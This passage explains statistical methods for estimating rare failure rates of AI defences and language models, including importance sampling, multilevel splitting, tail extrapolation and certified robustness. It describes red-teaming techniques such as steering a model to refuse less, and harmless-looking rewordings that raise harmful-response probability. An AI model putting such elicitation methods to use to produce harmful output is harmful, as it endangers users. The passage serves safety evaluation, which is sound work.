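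*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) compares self-driving cars with human drivers in the United States, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the evidence would apply only to software that stayed the same throughout.

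### Importance sampling

A tester can find more errors by drawing difficult inputs more often than they occur in the population, then correcting for the change. This method is called importance sampling. If $f(x)$ is the chance of drawing input $x$ from the population and $g(x)$ is its chance in the test, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,e(x_i)$$

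where $e(x_i)$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. An error on an input that the test draws 50 times too often counts as a fiftieth of an error.

Suppose 1% of photographs were taken at night, and a defence gets one in 10,000 of these wrong but never errs on daytime photographs. Its overall error rate is one in a million. A random sample of 100,000 photographs would contain 0.1 errors on average. If the tester instead takes half of the sample from night photographs, it contains five errors on average, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. With five errors, the estimate is $5\times0.02/100{,}000$, which equals the true rate of one in a million.

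Suppose the defence also gets one daytime photograph in 100,000 wrong, so its true error rate is about 11 in a million. There is a 61% chance that it makes no errors on the 50,000 daytime photographs in the test. The estimate then stays near one in a million, and nothing in the results shows that it is too low. The formula is still right on average because a daytime error, when one does occur, has a weight of almost 2 and pushes the estimate far too high.

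Kim and colleagues tested importance sampling on school mathematics problems whose names and numbers can be changed. Their program first draws these values at random, then draws the ones that occur in failures more often, and repeats. This works because failures cluster around particular values. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling to estimate the failure rate with the same precision.

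Each problem had only about 100,000 variants, so Kim and colleagues could run them all and check the estimates. The error rates they measured were mostly between 0.1% and 0.01%, well above the "five nines" rate of one in 100,000. They also left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures. Those are the cases most like a defence with a perfect score, where the program has no failures to learn from.

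With language models, a tester can also keep the prompt fixed and change the model so that it produces the unwanted output more often. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made a model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sampled responses from the altered model and weighted each by how likely the original model was to write it. The resulting estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

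Direct sampling used 10,000 responses per prompt, too few to confirm rates much below one in 10,000. The comparison also excluded prompts that produced no harmful response in those samples. Some estimates were far below one in 10,000. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated five-in-a-trillion chance of responding harmfully to a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. One of 25 harmless-looking rewordings raised the chance to 0.15%, about 300 million times as high. Even if the first estimate is right, it is a poor guide to the risk when users phrase the request differently. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm.

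### Importance sampling at one in a billion

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested much lower rates by choosing events whose probability they could compute without counting occurrences. In one type of event, a particular token (a word or word fragment) appears somewhere in a short text by GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Adding up the chosen token's probabilities over many texts gives an accurate reference rate even if the token never appears.

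Their method retrains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in texts of 50 tokens, about 1,100 samples were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Direct sampling needed about 92 million. Retraining used another 38,400 texts for each event, but the method still took less than 1/800 of the computation that direct sampling did.

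The method doesn't save compute when events are more common. In one test, three given words appeared in order with a probability of 0.26%, and retraining meant that the method used about 60 times as much compute as direct sampling. It used less only when the probability fell to somewhere between 0.01% and 0.003%. For the running example's 0.1% ceiling, direct counting would probably be better.

An estimate that is usually within a factor of ten can help organisers decide where to look for problems, but it is weak evidence that a model passes. To show a rate below one in a million, they would need an estimate below about one in 10 million. They would also have to assume that the method is as accurate for their model's failures as it was for GPT-2's tokens. Yang and colleagues guide the retraining with a signal chosen for each event, such as the average log-probability of the target token.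 If the signal does not capture some of the ways a failure can happen, the retrained model may almost never produce them, and the estimate can be far too low even though the observed weights look stable.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare error through a series of more common events. It dates from a 1951 paper on particle transmission, and Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. It needs a score $s$ that shows how close an input is to causing an error, such as the highest score for a wrong label minus the score for the right one. An error occurs when $s$ reaches zero. For one photograph and a limit on how much it may change, the method works as follows:

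1. Draw 10,000 altered versions at random and compute $s$ for each.
2. Keep the 1,000 versions closest to an error, and call the lowest score among them the first level, $L_1$.
3. Copy these until there are 10,000 again. Give each copy many small random changes, and reject any change that takes it below the level or outside the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero.

The error rate is the product of the shares kept:

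$$P(s\ge0)=P(s\ge L_1)\,P(s\ge L_2\mid s\ge L_1)\cdots P(s\ge0\mid s\ge L_{K-1})$$

If each round keeps a tenth, six rounds reach one in a million and 12 reach one in a trillion.

Each round takes many model runs because the copies need many changes before they resemble a fresh random sample. Webb and colleagues used 1,000 changes per copy, or 10 million model runs per round. With these settings, reaching an error rate of one in a million takes about 60 million runs, 20 times as many as direct counting needs to support that ceiling. Reaching one in a trillion takes about 120 million runs, while direct counting would take three trillion.

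Webb and colleagues tested the method on 500 safety properties of the collision-detection network. Earlier work had proved that 172 of these properties can fail for some input and that the other 328 always hold. Splitting classified all 500 correctly, while the direct test with 10 billion inputs missed eight of the 172 that can fail. The two methods gave similar rates for the more common violations, but there was no reference rate to check the estimates for the rarest ones.

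The settings can bias the estimates. Keeping half of the versions in each round instead of a tenth made the estimates less accurate for rarer errors, and colour photographs needed more changes per copy than handwritten digits. The method also stops and returns zero once its running estimate falls below a minimum set by the user, so a result of zero doesn't show that there are no errors. Any error it finds is real, whatever the settings. Webb and colleagues warn that the method may be unsuitable when a capable adversary is searching for the nearest error.

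Splitting also needs a score that rises as inputs get closer to an error. Brown and colleagues' few-line defence outputs only zeros and ones, so it has no levels between a correct answer and an error.

For some language-model failures, the score can be computed from the response alone. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses splitting to estimate how often a prompt makes a model write an extremely long response, with length as the score. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and it produced estimates with as few as 200 prompts. But it requires prompts that can change in small steps, so the paper generates them by converting random numbers into text using a second model's vocabulary. It describes the results as reference measures under this artificial distribution, not as estimates of how often real users would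 trigger the behaviour. A different second model changes the distribution and can change the rate.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

A tester can also estimate a rate without seeing a single failure, by fitting a curve to the inputs that came closest to one. Jones and colleagues do this with the probability $p$ that a prompt produces a harmful response. They convert each probability to a score

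$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises with $p$. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is close to a straight line at the high end:

$$\ln P(\text{score}>\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in a test of up to 1,000 prompts, then extend the line to predict the worst prompt among tens of thousands.

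The forecasts were tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Forecasts of the risk at 90,000 prompts, made from 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Neither method can replace a 95% upper bound, which should be too low at most 5% of the time.

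The fit depends on only ten prompts, so it varies from one test set to another. It also assumes that future prompts come from the same population and that the straight line continues beyond the data. A new kind of jailbreak that works nearly every time would break both assumptions.

### Three methods on the same known rates

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared estimates of rare output rates with rates measured by counting. They fed three small language models 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight kinds, such as Python code and Spanish words, and counted how often each model ranked each token highest. They then chose tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each method only 65,536 model runs to estimate those rates.

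Two of the methods use importance sampling, changing the input text to favour the target token. Another extrapolates from the model's activations by splitting each one into two uncorrelated parts and recombining parts from different inputs, so $n$ inputs give $n^2$ combinations. This would be accurate if the parts were independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, followed by this form of extrapolation. But many of the raw estimates were zero, and their measure of accuracy does not work with zeros. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known rates, which would not be available when testing a new model.

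Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment and added a splitting method that works on the activations. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it returned zero. Extrapolation overestimated the rates, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closest to the true rates on average, but its errors varied more from token to token, and some estimates were far too low.

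The best method therefore depends on which mistake is worse. Splitting did best or about equally well when Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but extrapolation did best when they penalised underestimates more heavily. For a pass mark, an underestimate can cause a false pass, so a method that tends to overestimate is safer. The reference rates are also somewhat noisy, because a token with a rate of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

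Importance sampling has another weakness that better search may not fix. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a kind of scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. This is one reason they want methods that analyze a model's internals without having to find a failure.

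### Randomised smoothing

Certification takes a different approach, proving that no change within a set limit can alter the answer for a particular image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier that adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and gives the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value and the top answer has probability at least $\underline p>1/2$, no change with a total size below

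$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$$

can alter the result. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. $\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a share $\underline p$ of the area below it.

The formula follows from how far an attacker can shift the noise. Changing the image by a distance $r$ moves the centre of the noisy copies by $r/\sigma$ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the top answer's probability from $\Phi(z)$ to $\Phi(z-r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half if $r$ is less than $\sigma z$.

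The tester estimates $\underline p$ by counting, with the same exact binomial bound that a benchmark uses for errors. With 100,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, perfect agreement gives

$$\underline p=0.001^{1/100{,}000}\approx0.99993$$

The certified radius is therefore at most about 3.8 noise standard deviations, no matter how robust the classifier is. Using 10 million copies raises this limit only to 4.8. More noise also gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify.

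The 0.1% allowance applies to each image, so over 6,300 images, up to about six certificates could be false on average. The running example's pass mark permits only two errors. Reducing the allowance to one in a million lowers the largest possible radius only slightly, from 3.8 to 3.6 standard deviations.

### Deterministic verification

Deterministic verification avoids the sampling risk. A program computes bounds on the network's outputs over every permitted change to an image. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for any other, the network makes no errors within that region. An exact answer can be impractical to compute because the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. Faster programs use looser bounds, so they may fail to certify an image that is robust. The network with 500 known properties had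 only six inputs. When Webb and colleagues tried a faster method on a handwritten-digit classifier, it ran out of memory at the two larger limits on image changes they tested.

Both approaches have since improved, but not to the accuracy a robustness challenge requires. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2023) used smoothing to certify correct answers on 71% of ImageNet photographs for changes of size 0.5. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about a third of one brightness step out of 255. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2024) used deterministic verification to certify about 63% of CIFAR-10 images when each pixel value could change by up to two steps, and about 35% when it could change by up to eight. Telling birds from bicycles is easier than either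 task, but a defence in the running example would need correct certificates on almost 80% of photographs.

A certificate covers every attack within its limit, including attacks nobody has invented, so organisers no longer need to sample attacks on a certified photograph. They still need to sample photographs, and showing that at most one answered photograph in a million lacks a correct certificate takes the same three million photographs as before. A certificate for small pixel changes also does not cover a rotated picture or a new photograph.

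### Choosing among the methods

The table compares the methods by the evidence above.

| Method | Rates reached | Main cost | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct counting | About $3/n$ with no errors | Three million labelled answers for one in a million | Errors under other inputs or attacks |
| Importance sampling | Tested down to one in a billion | A way to produce failures, often retraining | That the test covers every kind of failure |
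| Multilevel splitting | Tested down to one in a billion | Often millions of model runs | That the score leads to every kind of failure |
| Tail extrapolation | Forecasts for 90,000 prompts from 900 | Probabilities or scores for each input | That the trend continues beyond the data |
| Randomised smoothing | All changes within a radius, with a small chance of a false certificate | About 100,000 model runs per image | Larger or different changes, and other images |
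| Deterministic verification | No errors within a set limit | Computing that can grow too fast for large networks | Larger or different changes, and other images |

Only direct counting gives a confidence bound on the error rate over the whole population without further assumptions about where the errors are. If organisers already know some of a defence's errors, importance sampling can estimate how common errors of that kind are. Splitting suits a defence that has an informative score but no known errors. If the threat is limited to small pixel changes, certification gives the strongest guarantee for each image.

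It may be easier to change the system so that it can tolerate a higher error rate. If the system locks attackers out after ten tries, a 0.1% ceiling may be enough, and organisers can test that with about 3,000 answered inputs. The lockout then has to work even when an attacker opens new accounts.
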